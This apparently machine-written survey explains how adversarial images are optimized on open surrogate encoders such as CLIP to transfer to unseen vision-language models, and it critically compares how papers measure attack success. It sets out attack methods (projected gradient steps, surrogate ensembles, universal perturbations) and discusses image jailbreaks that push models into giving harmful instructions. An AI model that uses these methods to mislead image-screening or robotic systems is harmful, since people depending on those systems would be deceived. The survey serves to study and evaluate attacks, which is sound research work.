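# Techniques for Making Adversarial Images Transfer to Unseen Vision-Language Models

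## Adversarial images, surrogate models and transfer

An adversarial image is a picture altered so that a computer model misreads it. The change is usually so small that a person comparing the two versions may notice a faint grain at most, while the model's output describes an object or scene that is not there. Some adversarial images also mislead models that were not used to make them, a property researchers call transfer. Transfer matters because the companies behind the most widely used models keep the inner workings private, so outsiders cannot calculate which pixels to change. An attacker can only prepare the image on another model and hope that it also misleads the private one.

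Much of the work on transfer concerns image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a hundred transfer methods for these classifiers. Vision-language models (VLMs) take images and text and answer in text, so an attacker can try to make them give a full false description. Nearly every technique for doing this works on the part of the VLM that turns the image into numbers.

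### How a VLM reads an image

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a modern VLM into a vision encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins the two. The vision encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers). Most current encoders follow the vision transformer from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020), which applies the type of network behind modern language models directly to a sequence of image patches.

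The encoder first cuts the image into small squares. For example, a 224 by 224 pixel image gives 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. The encoder flattens each square into a list of colour values and multiplies the list by a learned matrix, which gives one vector per square. A stack of attention layers then updates each vector with information from all the others. The final vector for each square is called its patch token. The token for a patch of grass may therefore carry information about the dog standing on it. Encoders such as CLIP's also compute an embedding, a single vector that summarizes the whole image.

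The joining mechanism can be very simple. LLaVA, an early open VLM built from existing parts (Liu, Li and colleagues, *Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023), multiplies each patch token by one learned matrix to match the length of the language model's word vectors. Newer models do somewhat more. In Qwen3-VL, a small network merges each two-by-two block of patch tokens into one, and further tokens from three depths of the encoder go straight into the first three layers of the language model (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The principle has stayed the same, though, and in the preceding model, Qwen2.5-VL, patch vectors enter the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token" (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026). The language model then writes its answer piece by piece, predicting each piece from the image vectors, the question and the words it has already produced.

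The language model receives only the encoder's output, not the image's pixels. If the encoder's output for a photograph of a beach resembles its output for a photograph of a cat, the language model will describe a cat. An attacker who controls the encoder's output therefore doesn't need to attack the language model itself.

Many attacks alter an image to change its embedding, because a single vector is an easier target. But in a model like LLaVA, the language model receives the patch tokens, so these attacks depend on the patch tokens changing along with the embedding.

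### CLIP and cosine similarity

CLIP is the usual stand-in for an unknown encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it at OpenAI on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Its image encoder and text encoder produce embeddings with the same number of dimensions, so a picture can be compared with a sentence. The comparison uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$: $\cos(u,v) = u \cdot v / (\|u\|\|v\|)$. Whatever the vectors' lengths, it is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96.

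At each training step, CLIP receives a batch of N images with their N texts. Training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N wrong combinations. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step pushed apart more than a billion wrong combinations. A photograph of a harbour ends up close to sentences about harbours and far from sentences about kitchens. Training never compares two images directly, but two photographs of harbours should also end up close together because both must be close to the same sentences. Attackers therefore use the similarity of two image embeddings as a rough measure of shared content.

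CLIP's weights are public, and many VLMs use CLIP or a related model as their image encoder. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) lists the encoders of several common test models: LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use a CLIP encoder unchanged, BLIP-2 uses a variant called EVA-CLIP, and InternVL3 and Kimi-VL have their own encoders. Even when a VLM's encoder starts from public weights, further training may change it. The Qwen Team started with SigLIP-2, a published image-text encoder, and trained it further with the rest of Qwen3-VL on trillions of tokens. For closed commercial models, the attacker does not know which encoder is used.

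### The attacker's problem

An attacker starts by altering a source image. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to output a description of a different image, called the target image. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model's output is wrong in any way. The attacker computes the changes using an open model, the surrogate, and then gives the altered image to an unseen model, the victim.

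A threat model states what an attacker knows, wants and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023), one of the first studies of targeted transfer to VLMs, assumes an attacker who has no access to the victim model's internals, wants it to give a chosen false answer, and can make a small change to the image but not alter the accompanying question. It also tests attackers who can send the victim many trial images and learn from its answers. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does not allow this, so its attacker sees no output from the victim before the image is finished. This stricter setting is transfer in the proper sense, and the attacker must rely entirely on the surrogate.

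*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) pairs 1,000 source images with 1,000 randomly drawn target photographs, uses three CLIP models as surrogates and tests the resulting images on 15 victim models.

The pixel budget, ε, limits how far each colour value in an image may move. Each pixel has three values between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. With ε = 16, a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 104 to 136, a change of at most about 6 percent of the range. A value of 250 can rise only to 255, the top of the scale. Papers call this an ℓ∞ bound, meaning a limit on the largest single change, and those that scale colours from 0 to 1 write the same budget as 16/255. Although each change is small, the attacker can coordinate changes to all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 image.

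Zhao and colleagues used a perturbation budget of ε = 8, about 3 percent of the pixel range. When they tested budgets from 2 to 64 on one victim model, image quality kept falling as the budget grew, but the effect on the model's answers levelled off. Wang and colleagues describe a budget of 16 as common practice for classifiers.

In its basic form, then, the targeted attack is an optimization problem: among all pictures within the budget of the source, find the one whose surrogate embedding is most similar to the target's. Trying out pictures at random would be hopeless. Because the surrogate is open, the attacker can instead calculate a gradient, a list with one number for each colour value, where each number gives the rate at which the similarity would change if that value rose a little. The attacker moves every colour value a small step in the direction that raises the similarity, pulls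 back any value that has left the budget, and repeats:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x}\cos\big(f(x_t),\, f(x_{\mathrm{tar}})\big)\Big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the picture after $t$ steps, $x_{\mathrm{tar}}$ is the target image, $f$ is the surrogate's encoder and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, up or down. The symbol $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ stands for projection, which pulls the picture back within the budget and gives projected gradient steps their name. If a red value that began at 120 has climbed to 137 under a budget of 16, projection returns it to 136. An untargeted attack uses the same loop with a different goal, such as pushing the embedding away from a correct caption.

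### Overfitting to the surrogate

This loop almost always fools the surrogate, but images made with the plain version often fail to transfer to other models. Wang and colleagues ran it untargeted on a ResNet-50, a widely used classifier of an older design. Ten small steps fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.6 percent of images but a vision transformer on only 7.5 percent. A single large step fooled the ResNet-50 on only 49.2 percent, but it beat the ten-step version on all seven of the other ordinary classifiers, with 11.9 percent on the vision transformer. The size of the change may explain part of this, since one full step moves nearly every colour value to the edge of the budget while ten small steps partly cancel out. But another ten-step variant in the same comparison, which steadies each gradient with gradients from earlier steps and from nearby images, also scored 99.6 percent on the surrogate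 and reached 31.9 percent on the vision transformer, about four times the plain ten-step version's rate.

The standard explanation for poor transfer is that the adversarial image overfits the surrogate. A model overfits when it learns accidental features of its training examples that don't hold for new ones. In a transfer attack, the image is what gets optimized, and the surrogate takes the place of the training examples. Any encoder responds to some patterns because they occur with cats or harbours, and to others because of accidents of its architecture and training. The gradient doesn't distinguish between the two. If a quirk of the surrogate raises the similarity faster than cat-like features would, the optimizer uses the perturbation budget on the quirk, and an encoder without that quirk represents the image as a slightly noisy beach.

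Zhao and colleagues optimized photographs to match target captions, and the similarity between photograph and caption on one CLIP surrogate averaged 0.576. Pictures that an image generator had made from the same captions scored only 0.261. The optimization probably exploited that encoder's scoring rather than making the photographs look more like what the captions describe.

Some victims are affected much more than others. Zhao and colleagues scored each victim's answers by their similarity to the target text. Matching target images raised the score from 0.450 to 0.755 for BLIP, a small VLM, but only from 0.388 to 0.400 for LLaVA. LLaVA's own encoder is a CLIP model, so belonging to the same family as the surrogate was not enough. The perturbation budget does not seem to have been the obstacle either, because LLaVA's score rose to 0.542 once the attacker could also query it. More effective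 images therefore existed, but the surrogate's gradients did not lead to them.

Yu and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the surrogate's quirks. They optimized some perturbations on ordinary photographs and others on images with no recognizable content, either random noise or the average of all images in a dataset. They then added each perturbation to normal pictures. The perturbations from empty images still worked on the CLIP surrogate, so much of their effect must come from the surrogate and little from image content. Compared with perturbations made on real photographs, they lost more of their effect on ALBEF and TCL, two image-text models of a different design, but kept more of it on a second CLIP model. The published rates are relative to success on the surrogate, so they measure how much of the effect is lost in transfer and don't show which perturbation is stronger overall.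 The gradients fit the same account, since those from real photographs agreed better with the gradients of ALBEF and TCL. A small step transfers when it also moves the victim model's output toward the attacker's goal, which depends on how closely the two models' gradients align.

This is decent evidence that surrogate-specific directions exist, but it does not show that they account for every failure, since a victim may also resize the picture, split it into patches differently or have a better encoder. Still, most proposals for raising transfer make sense as remedies against overfitting, and several have a counterpart in ordinary machine learning. Optimizing against several surrogates resembles training on more examples, because exploiting a quirk of one model helps little if the others do not share it. Shifting, rescaling or cropping the picture between steps breaks patterns that work only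 in one exact position. Losses on the encoder's internal features, and guidance from sets of captions and images, replace a single, easily exploited number with a goal that should be harder to meet by accident. A network that learns to generate perturbations for many pictures cannot tailor a trick to each one, and a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise, keeps the result close to natural pictures.

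Researchers disagree about how much of the problem these remedies have solved. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, report success rates above 90 percent on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, by their own measure of a matching description. They also found that matching whole images gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest transfer, which is again what one would expect from overfitting. More than a year later, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes existing targeted attacks as having limited effect on advanced closed models, and attributes this partly to features specific to the surrogate. Both papers propose a new attack, so the first team had reason to emphasize its success and the second to emphasize the remaining problem.

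### Misreading an image and breaking a rule

The attacks described so far change what the victim model perceives, so that it reports a cat where there is a beach. An attacker may instead want a jailbreak, an image that makes the VLM break its rules and, for example, give harmful instructions that it would normally refuse. The two goals are easy to confuse because both use gradients and small changes to pixels, but the evidence on transfer is very different.

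Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, optimized images to draw harmful answers from VLMs and tested them across more than 40 open models. Every image worked on the model it was optimized against, but almost none worked on any other, even when the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model. Optimizing against eight VLMs at once did not help. The exceptions were near copies of the attacked model that had started from the same weights and received only additional training data. On these, harmfulness as judged by another model rose from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 87.5 percent on the attacked model. Schaeffer and colleagues note that their failure to find transferable jailbreaks does not prove that none exist.

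*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for why this is so much harder. It distinguishes attacks on the data that all models share from attacks on a model's private representation of that data. Suppose one network computes its output as $w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal vector for the input $x$. A second network stores the same vector rotated and undoes the rotation at the end, so its outputs are identical. Any change to $x$ therefore has the same effect on both. A change $\delta$ added directly to the internal vector shifts the first output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot Q\delta$, where $Q$ is the rotation. For a random rotation, these two shifts are almost unrelated. With 4,096 internal dimensions, an attack on the first network shifts the second network's output by, on average, only about 1 percent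 as much in size, and is as likely to shift it in the wrong direction as the right one. The language model in a VLM receives an image as a set of internal vectors, so on this view an image jailbreak is an attack on a private representation.

Li and colleagues' results show that adversarial images can transfer between VLMs, which the argument seems to rule out. Attacks on perception probably transfer because they take effect earlier than jailbreaks do. The vision encoders all take pixels as input, and encoders with similar training should detect the same content in a picture even if they represent it with different vectors. A jailbreak has to get through the encoder and then push one particular language model in one particular direction. This explanation fits Gupta and colleagues' theory, but their own VLM experiments concern jailbreaks and don't test it.

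Researchers who work on improving transfer to VLMs measure perception almost exclusively. They prompt the victim model to describe the image and compare its description with the target. A high score means that the model misperceived the image, but it may refuse harmful requests as reliably as before. Misperception alone can still cause harm when a VLM screens images for other people or a robot acts on the VLM's output.

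## How a successful transfer is measured

Successes are easy to count when the victim is an image classifier. For untargeted attacks, Wang and colleagues count a success whenever the predicted label differs from the true label. A VLM answers in free text, so scoring an attack requires deciding whether the VLM's description is close enough to the target image. Recent papers use another language model as the judge. A reported success rate therefore depends on the judge as well as on the attack and the victim model.

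### Similarity scores and keywords

Li and colleagues, whose attack goes by the name M-Attack, use two measures. The attack success rate (ASR) needs two captions for each pair of images. The victim describes the adversarial image and, separately, the target image, and the judge rates how similar the two captions are in meaning on a scale from 0 to 1. For N pairs with scores $s_i$ and a threshold τ,

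$$\mathrm{ASR}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[s_i > \tau]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues set τ to 0.3. Their instructions tell the judge to ignore fine detail. Captions with the same subject but missing details should get 0.5 to 0.7, and captions that are "related but not highly similar" should get 0.3 to 0.5. So an image can count as a success when the victim's caption merely shares a theme with the target.

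The keyword matching rate (KMR) replaces the target's caption with keywords written by people, such as "kid, eating, cake". A model (GPT-4o in this case) looks for each keyword in the victim's description of the adversarial image and accepts near-synonyms, such as "chew" for "bite". Li and colleagues checked a fifth of its output by hand. If description $i$ matches $m_i$ of the target's $k_i$ keywords,

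$$\mathrm{KMR}(\kappa) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\frac{m_i}{k_i} \ge \kappa\right]$$

The threshold κ is 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. Targets typically have one to four keywords, so a single match is enough at 0.25. A threshold of 0.5 requires matching about half the keywords, and 1.0 requires matching all of them.

Suppose the target image shows a dog catching a frisbee in a park, with the keywords "dog, catching, frisbee, park". The victim model describes the adversarial image as "a puppy asleep on a blanket by the sea". The puppy counts as a dog, so the caption matches one keyword in four, which passes KMR at 0.25 but fails at 0.5 and 1.0. A judge might give it a similarity of 0.4 because the captions share only a dog. That score passes a threshold of 0.3 but fails one of 0.5. A more lenient judge might give the same caption 0.6, which would pass both thresholds.

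The loosest keyword test also records matches for attacks that hardly work. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026; a different team from the Zhao and colleagues of 2023) tested AttackVLM, the plain embedding-matching attack from 2023, on GPT-6 Astra. Its ASR was at most 2 percent, but its KMR at 0.25 was still 13 to 14 percent. Some of these matches are probably coincidences, since a source photograph may contain a person or a tree that the target's keywords also mention. A KMR of 15 percent at this threshold is therefore little evidence that an attack works.

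Both measures record only whether the victim's response contains the chosen false content, so an attack can fail on either one even when the victim misreads the image. Li and colleagues looked at the failed images of three earlier attacks and found many vague descriptions, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". These made up 6 to 21 percent of the failures on GPT-4o and 45 to 76 percent on Gemini 2.0.

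### One attack, three very different results

Three papers compare their attacks with AnyAttack, which trains a network to generate perturbations, and all three use a pixel budget of 16. Li and colleagues report that AnyAttack has an attack success rate of 42 percent on GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues, who introduce M-Attack-V2, report 28 percent on GPT-6 Astra. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, which introduces the IAU-FOA attack, reports AnyAttack scores between 0.4 and 0.9 percent on six commercial models.

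The threshold explains part of this. The first two papers use 0.3, while IAU-FOA requires at least 0.5. Li and colleagues also varied the threshold in a test with 1,000 images. On GPT-4o, raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 cut AnyAttack's success rate from 41.9 to 8.2 percent and M-Attack's from 86.8 to 61.4 percent. About a third of AnyAttack's images scored between 0.3 and 0.4, just above the usual threshold. On Claude 3.5, the higher threshold also changed which attack did better. AnyAttack led by 21.1 to 19.4 percent at 0.3, but M-Attack led by 5.5 to 4.6 percent at 0.5.

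But 8 percent is still about ten times what the IAU-FOA team measured. Their paper also gives the average similarity score, which does not depend on a threshold. For AnyAttack it was at most 0.032 on each commercial victim. Since scores can't be negative, an average that low means at most about 11 percent of the images could have reached the looser threshold of 0.3. Zhao and colleagues measured 19 to 49 percent on their six commercial victims.

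It seems unlikely that the victims are that much harder to fool. AnyAttack also scored only 2.3 percent on LLaVA-1.6-7B, a small open model that is much older than the commercial ones, and M-Attack reached 22 to 54 percent on the same six commercial victims with the same threshold. Newer victims may explain some of the drop from 42 to 28 percent, but here the judge changed as well. AnyAttack's KMR at 0.25 was 44 percent on GPT-4o and 48 percent on GPT-6 Astra, so the target's keywords appeared at least as often in the newer model's descriptions, while the similarity score passed less often. The newer judge may score similarity more strictly or match keywords more leniently, or GPT-6 Astra may mention the target's content alongside more of the source's.

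That leaves the re-implementation and the choice of images. The IAU-FOA team drew their targets from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and ran AnyAttack with their own five surrogates. An attack that optimizes each image separately can switch surrogates easily. A network already trained against particular surrogates presumably needs more training to switch, and a poor result may reflect that training rather than the method.

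Small differences in how the images are handled could also matter. AnyAttack's ASR was only 5 percent when Zhao and colleagues compressed its images as JPEG files before showing them to GPT-4o. It was also 5 percent when the source images were chest X-rays or aerial photographs. The IAU-FOA paper doesn't indicate that compression caused its low figure, but the example shows that an attack can go from moderate success to almost none even when the victim and the threshold stay the same. The re-implementation, including the images and their handling, is the most likely source of the remaining gap, but the published results aren't enough to determine which part is responsible.

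### Sampling error

Many of these rates come from only 100 pairs of images. Suppose an attack succeeds on 60 of them. If the pairs are a random sample, the standard error of the rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.049$$

and the 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 50 to 70 percent. With 1,000 pairs it would be about 57 to 63 percent. For two attacks near 60 percent, each with its own sample of 100 pairs, a difference of less than about 14 points could easily be chance.

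Papers usually test rival attacks on the same pairs, which helps make the comparison fair. The IAU-FOA team ran some experiments on 100 pairs and their main comparison on 1,000. Averaged over the same six commercial victims, their attack scored 85.5 percent on the small set and 75.0 percent on the large one. The small set was probably easier for every attack, since M-Attack-V2 also dropped from 63.8 to 53.7 percent and MPCAttack, another rival, from 69.0 to 58.9 percent. Tuning is a less likely explanation, although the team chose several settings by their results on 100 pairs. Each attack's rate was about ten points higher on the small set, but the lead of one attack over another barely changed.

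Testing more victims does not fix this, because all six models saw the same 100 pairs. Six hundred answers are not 600 independent trials.

M-Attack's ASR on GPT-4o fell similarly, from 95 percent with 100 images to 87 percent with 1,000, so the "over 90%" in the title of Li and colleagues' paper holds only for the smaller test. Sampling error matters even more in ablations, where the differences are often small. When Zhao and colleagues removed the momentum component from M-Attack-V2, its ASR on GPT-6 Astra rose from 68 to 70 percent, a net difference of two images.

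The ideal way to compare two attacks is to count the pairs on which one succeeds and the other fails. This removes the effect of easy and hard pairs, but it requires the result for each image, and the published tables contain only totals.

### Two results for the same attack and victim

Zhao and colleagues report different ASRs for M-Attack-V2 on the same model. On GPT-6 Luna, it scores 76 percent in their comparison with other attacks, but the full method scores 58 percent in both their component ablation and their test of different pixel budgets, with the same budget of 16. A table on step sizes gives 72 percent for what should also be the default setting. The main comparison doesn't always give the higher figure. On GPT-6 Astra, M-Attack-V2 scores 60 percent there and 68 percent in the ablation and the pixel budget test.

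The competing attacks' results on GPT-6 Luna are identical in the main comparison and the budget test, including M-Attack's 24 percent. Apparently Zhao and colleagues reused these results and re-evaluated only their own attack. Their attack's KMR at 0.25 also fell, from 78 to 53 percent, which suggests that the victim's captions differed between the two tests, not only the judge's similarity scores.

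Zhao and colleagues do not explain the gap. They do remark that results on GPT-6 Luna range from 58 to 80 percent across settings without a consistent trend, but this concerns changes to the settings. They queried the commercial models with default sampling, so the same image can get different captions. But even if all 100 answers in each test were fresh random draws, a gap of 18 points would arise less than one time in a hundred. The researchers may have made new adversarial images for the second test, or the provider may have updated the model in between.

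Whatever caused the inconsistency had a larger effect than some of the components under study. Removing the averaging over several crops, which Zhao and colleagues present as one of the two main sources of improvement, lowered the score on GPT-6 Luna by 14 points. In the test with 1,000 pairs, M-Attack-V2 scored 61 percent on this model, closer to the lower figure. It still led the other attacks in that test by a wide margin, so the inconsistency casts more doubt on the size of its advantage than on whether it has one.

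### Changing judges and victims

Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge their tests on older victim models and GPT-6.1 Sol for the newer ones. GPT-6.1 Sol is also one of the victims, so it rates the similarity of its own captions. This doesn't necessarily bias the results, but it makes comparisons across model generations hard to interpret. Scoring one set of captions with both judges would separate the effect of the judge from that of the victim, but Zhao and colleagues do not report doing this.

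For the 1,000-pair test, GPT-6 Astra wrote the keywords for 900 targets because people had labelled only 100. On those 100, its keywords led to the same verdict as the human ones for 87 to 93 percent of images, depending on the threshold. The overall success rates differed by up to 9 points, which is acceptable for telling a strong attack from a weak one but too much for ranking attacks with similar success rates.

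Results on commercial victim models are also hard to reproduce, because a provider can change the model after the test. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their absolute rates may shift for this reason. They name a dated version of o3, so later readers at least know what they tested. A product name alone doesn't guarantee that a second team will query the same model.

Newer models can be either harder or easier to fool than their predecessors. M-Attack's ASR fell from 95 percent on GPT-4o to 40 percent on GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 29 percent on Claude 3.5 to 85 percent on Claude Sonnet 5.5. These figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different judges, but that can hardly explain such large changes in opposite directions. An attack's success rate on an older model is therefore a poor guide to its success rate on the same company's current model.

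### Running a rival's attack

Researchers who propose an attack usually run the competing attacks themselves. They know their own method best and have more reason to fix it when it fails. Wang and colleagues tested classifier attacks under shared settings and found that some published methods did not beat established baselines, which they take as a sign that earlier comparisons were unfair.

Some difficulties are mundane. The program for SSA-CWA, an older attack, reads its image files in alphabetical order, so Zhao and colleagues had to make sure they scored each image against the target it was made for. Otherwise, a working attack would look like a failure. Some of the images needed by SGHA-Attack, another method they compared against, were not public, so they used the substitute built into its official code. The attack scored 4 percent or less on every commercial victim model, and outsiders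 can't tell how much the substitute contributed to that low score.

Giving every attack the same surrogates sometimes makes a comparison fairer. Zhao and colleagues tested M-Attack-V2 with the same five surrogates that the IAU-FOA team used for it. On the three GPT-6 models, it did slightly to considerably better than with its own four, so that choice probably did not put it at a disadvantage. The same can't be assumed for AnyAttack, whose network needs training. A safer approach is to score images made by the rival team, as Zhao and colleagues did for FOA-Attack, the predecessor of IAU-FOA, in their 1,000-pair test.

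## Combining several surrogate models

An attacker can optimize one image against several surrogates at once, a set-up called an ensemble. The simplest ensemble averages the similarity to the target over all surrogates. With encoders $f_1$ to $f_m$, a source image $x$, a target image $x_{\mathrm{tar}}$ and a perturbation δ, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(f_j(x+\delta),\, f_j(x_{\mathrm{tar}})\big)$$

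The attack averages the surrogates' similarity scores, which are single numbers, because different encoders produce embeddings with different numbers of dimensions, which can't be averaged directly. The gradient of the average is the average of the gradients, so the optimization loop changes only in that each step needs a gradient from every surrogate.

Suppose a picture has only two colour values, and the first surrogate's gradient is (3, 1). Raising either value increases that surrogate's similarity, and the first value matters three times as much as the second. If the second surrogate's gradient is (−2, 1), the two gradients have opposite signs for the first value and the same sign for the second. Their average is (0.5, 1). The first component is now half the size of the second, instead of three times its size as in the first surrogate, and the second component is unchanged.

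The average gradient still has a component in the direction where the two surrogates disagree. A small step along (0.5, 1) raises the first surrogate's similarity by 2.5 units and leaves the second's unchanged, since −2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 0. An attack that keeps only the sign of the gradient would step along (1, 1), which raises the first surrogate's similarity by 4 units and lowers the second's by 1. Adding a third surrogate with the gradient (−1, 1) would bring the average to (0, 1), and a step in that direction raises similarity on all three.

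Averaging can help only if the surrogates and the victim share some direction. Li and colleagues assume that they do, because VLMs should respond to some of the same visual content. Schaeffer and colleagues' attempt with eight VLMs suggests that this assumption fails for jailbreaks.

Building an ensemble means choosing how many surrogates to include, which ones, and how to weight them. Researchers often change two of these at once, which makes it hard to tell which change caused an improvement.

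### How many surrogates

Suppose the quirks of each surrogate add random error with variance σ² to its gradient, and the errors of any two surrogates have correlation ρ. The average over $m$ surrogates then has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{m-1}{m}\,\rho\right)$$

If the surrogates' quirks are uncorrelated, using sixteen surrogates leaves one sixteenth of the variance. If the quirks have a correlation of 0.3, sixteen surrogates leave 34 percent, and adding more cannot reduce it below 30 percent. Gains should therefore be large for the first few surrogates and small afterwards, especially if the surrogates resemble each other.

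The results of Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, follow this pattern. They computed universal perturbations, each of which an attacker can add to any photograph, with a pixel budget of 12. Their main tests are untargeted, so the perturbation only has to push each picture's embedding away from the clean picture's. They drew the surrogates from pools of 16, 32 or 64 CLIP encoders and tested on models outside the pools.

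Computing 64 gradients at every step would be slow, so X-Transfer uses only a few encoders per step and chooses them afresh each time. The method comes from the problem of a gambler who must find the best of many slot machines while playing them. Each encoder $i$ gets a score

$$R_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

where $R_i$ is a running average of the similarity that remains between the altered and the clean pictures, $n_i$ is the number of times X-Transfer has used the encoder, and $n$ is the total for all encoders. A high $R_i$ means that the pattern does not yet fool this encoder. The second term favours encoders that have had few turns.

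Huang and colleagues define success as the share of a model's original performance that the attack removes, so a fall in accuracy from 80 to 20 percent counts as 75 percent. Across nine CLIP victim models and eight classification datasets, average success was 48.4 percent with one surrogate encoder, 69.2 percent with a pool of 16, 73.6 percent with 32 and 75.6 percent with 64, so the gains shrank as the pool grew.

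The number of encoders used per step also grew with the pool, from 4 to 8 to 16, but this probably matters less than the size of the pool. With the pool of 16, using one encoder per step worked about as well as using all 16, and took 0.3 GPU-days instead of 8. So it seems to be enough to optimize the pattern against many different encoders over the whole run, without averaging their gradients in the same step.

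The reward $R_i$ seems to play a smaller role in the method's success than Huang and colleagues claim. In their ablation, choosing encoders at random from the pool gave 66.9 percent, against 69.2 percent for the scoring rule. Random choice therefore brought 18.5 of the 20.8 points gained over a single surrogate.

They also tested four open VLMs: OpenFlamingo, LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2. Using the pool of 64 surrogate encoders instead of one increased the drop in caption quality on everyday photographs from 9 to 30 percent for LLaVA and from 19 to 64 percent for BLIP-2. Going from 32 to 64 encoders strengthened the attack in all eight captioning tests but weakened it in five of the eight tests that asked questions about images. All four VLMs are small and old, and degrading a caption is much easier than replacing it with one the attacker chose.

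Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, report high success rates with a single CLIP model. Their attack, UnivIntruder, also computes a universal pattern, but a targeted one. The attacker names the target class and all the other classes in words. For each training picture, the attack measures how the pattern shifts the image embedding. It optimizes the pattern so that this shift points in the same direction as the difference between the text embeddings of the target class and the true class, and fits the target class better than any other.

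The attack was tested on 85 classifiers for four image datasets. Its highest success rates were 99.4 percent on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 85.1 percent on the much harder ImageNet. The highest rates were 84 percent on image search engines such as Google and Baidu, and 80 percent on GPT-4 and Claude 3.5.

The two papers set very different tasks, so UnivIntruder's high success rate with one surrogate doesn't show that ensembles are unnecessary. UnivIntruder has to convey one class, usually to a model that must pick from a list the attacker knows. It doesn't have to make a VLM describe the contents of a particular photograph. Its single pattern must also work on many pictures, which are randomly rotated, rescaled and shifted during optimization. This variety in the data helps prevent overfitting and may partly replace variety in the models. A second surrogate might still have improved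 the attack.

The most direct evidence that ensembles help targeted attacks on commercial VLMs is an ablation of M-Attack, which matches random crops of the source and target images on three CLIP models. Li and colleagues report that removing the ensemble reduced KMR and ASR by 40 percent, but don't say whether they mean percentage points or a share of the original rate. The distinction hardly matters on GPT-4o, where a starting rate of 95 percent would fall to 55 or 57. On Claude 3.5 the full attack reached only 29 percent, so the rate could not have fallen by 40 points. Either way, the loss is large for a change from three surrogates to one, but the ablation doesn't show how much of it comes from using fewer surrogates and how much from losing the differences between them.

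### Which surrogates

Li and colleagues chose CLIP models that cut the image into square patches 14, 16 or 32 pixels wide. When they plotted the perturbations, those from encoders with small patches had finer detail, while those from encoders with 32-pixel patches had a clearer overall structure. They argue that an ensemble combines the detail and the structure.

Zhao and colleagues tested this more systematically for M-Attack-V2. They made adversarial images for 1,000 pairs on each of ten encoders and scored how well the images transferred to the other nine, apparently by their similarity to the target in each of those encoders' embedding spaces. They concluded that transfer is hardest between encoders with different patch sizes, and chose their surrogates accordingly.

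Their results only partly support this. Scores from two receiving encoders may not be comparable, because some encoders give higher similarities to any pair of images. It is safer to compare how well different surrogates transfer to the same receiving encoder. The table does this for the six CLIP encoders, using averages calculated from those results. Three of the six were trained on LAION, a public collection of image-text pairs.

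| Receiving encoder | Score from the other CLIP encoder with the same patch size | Average score from the four CLIP encoders with other patch sizes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, patch 14 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| LAION CLIP, patch 14 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| OpenAI CLIP, patch 16 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| LAION CLIP, patch 16 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| OpenAI CLIP, patch 32 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| LAION CLIP, patch 32 | 0.49 | 0.30 |

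A matching patch size makes a large difference only for the two encoders with patch size 32. For the others, the effect is small and sometimes negative. Images also transferred better from the patch-32 encoders to the patch-16 encoders (scores of 0.53 to 0.61) than in the reverse direction (0.27 to 0.39). One possible reason, which Zhao and colleagues do not test, is that a coarse pattern survives when an encoder cuts it into smaller squares, while fine detail gets lost in larger ones.

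The kind of training also matters. The same comparison includes three sizes of DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text. For the base and large versions, images made with another DINOv2 model scored 0.32 to 0.51, while those made with CLIP models scored at most 0.24. Huang and colleagues also found that surrogates built on convolution, an older architecture that slides small filters over the picture, transferred poorly to transformers, although transformers transferred fairly well to convolutional models.

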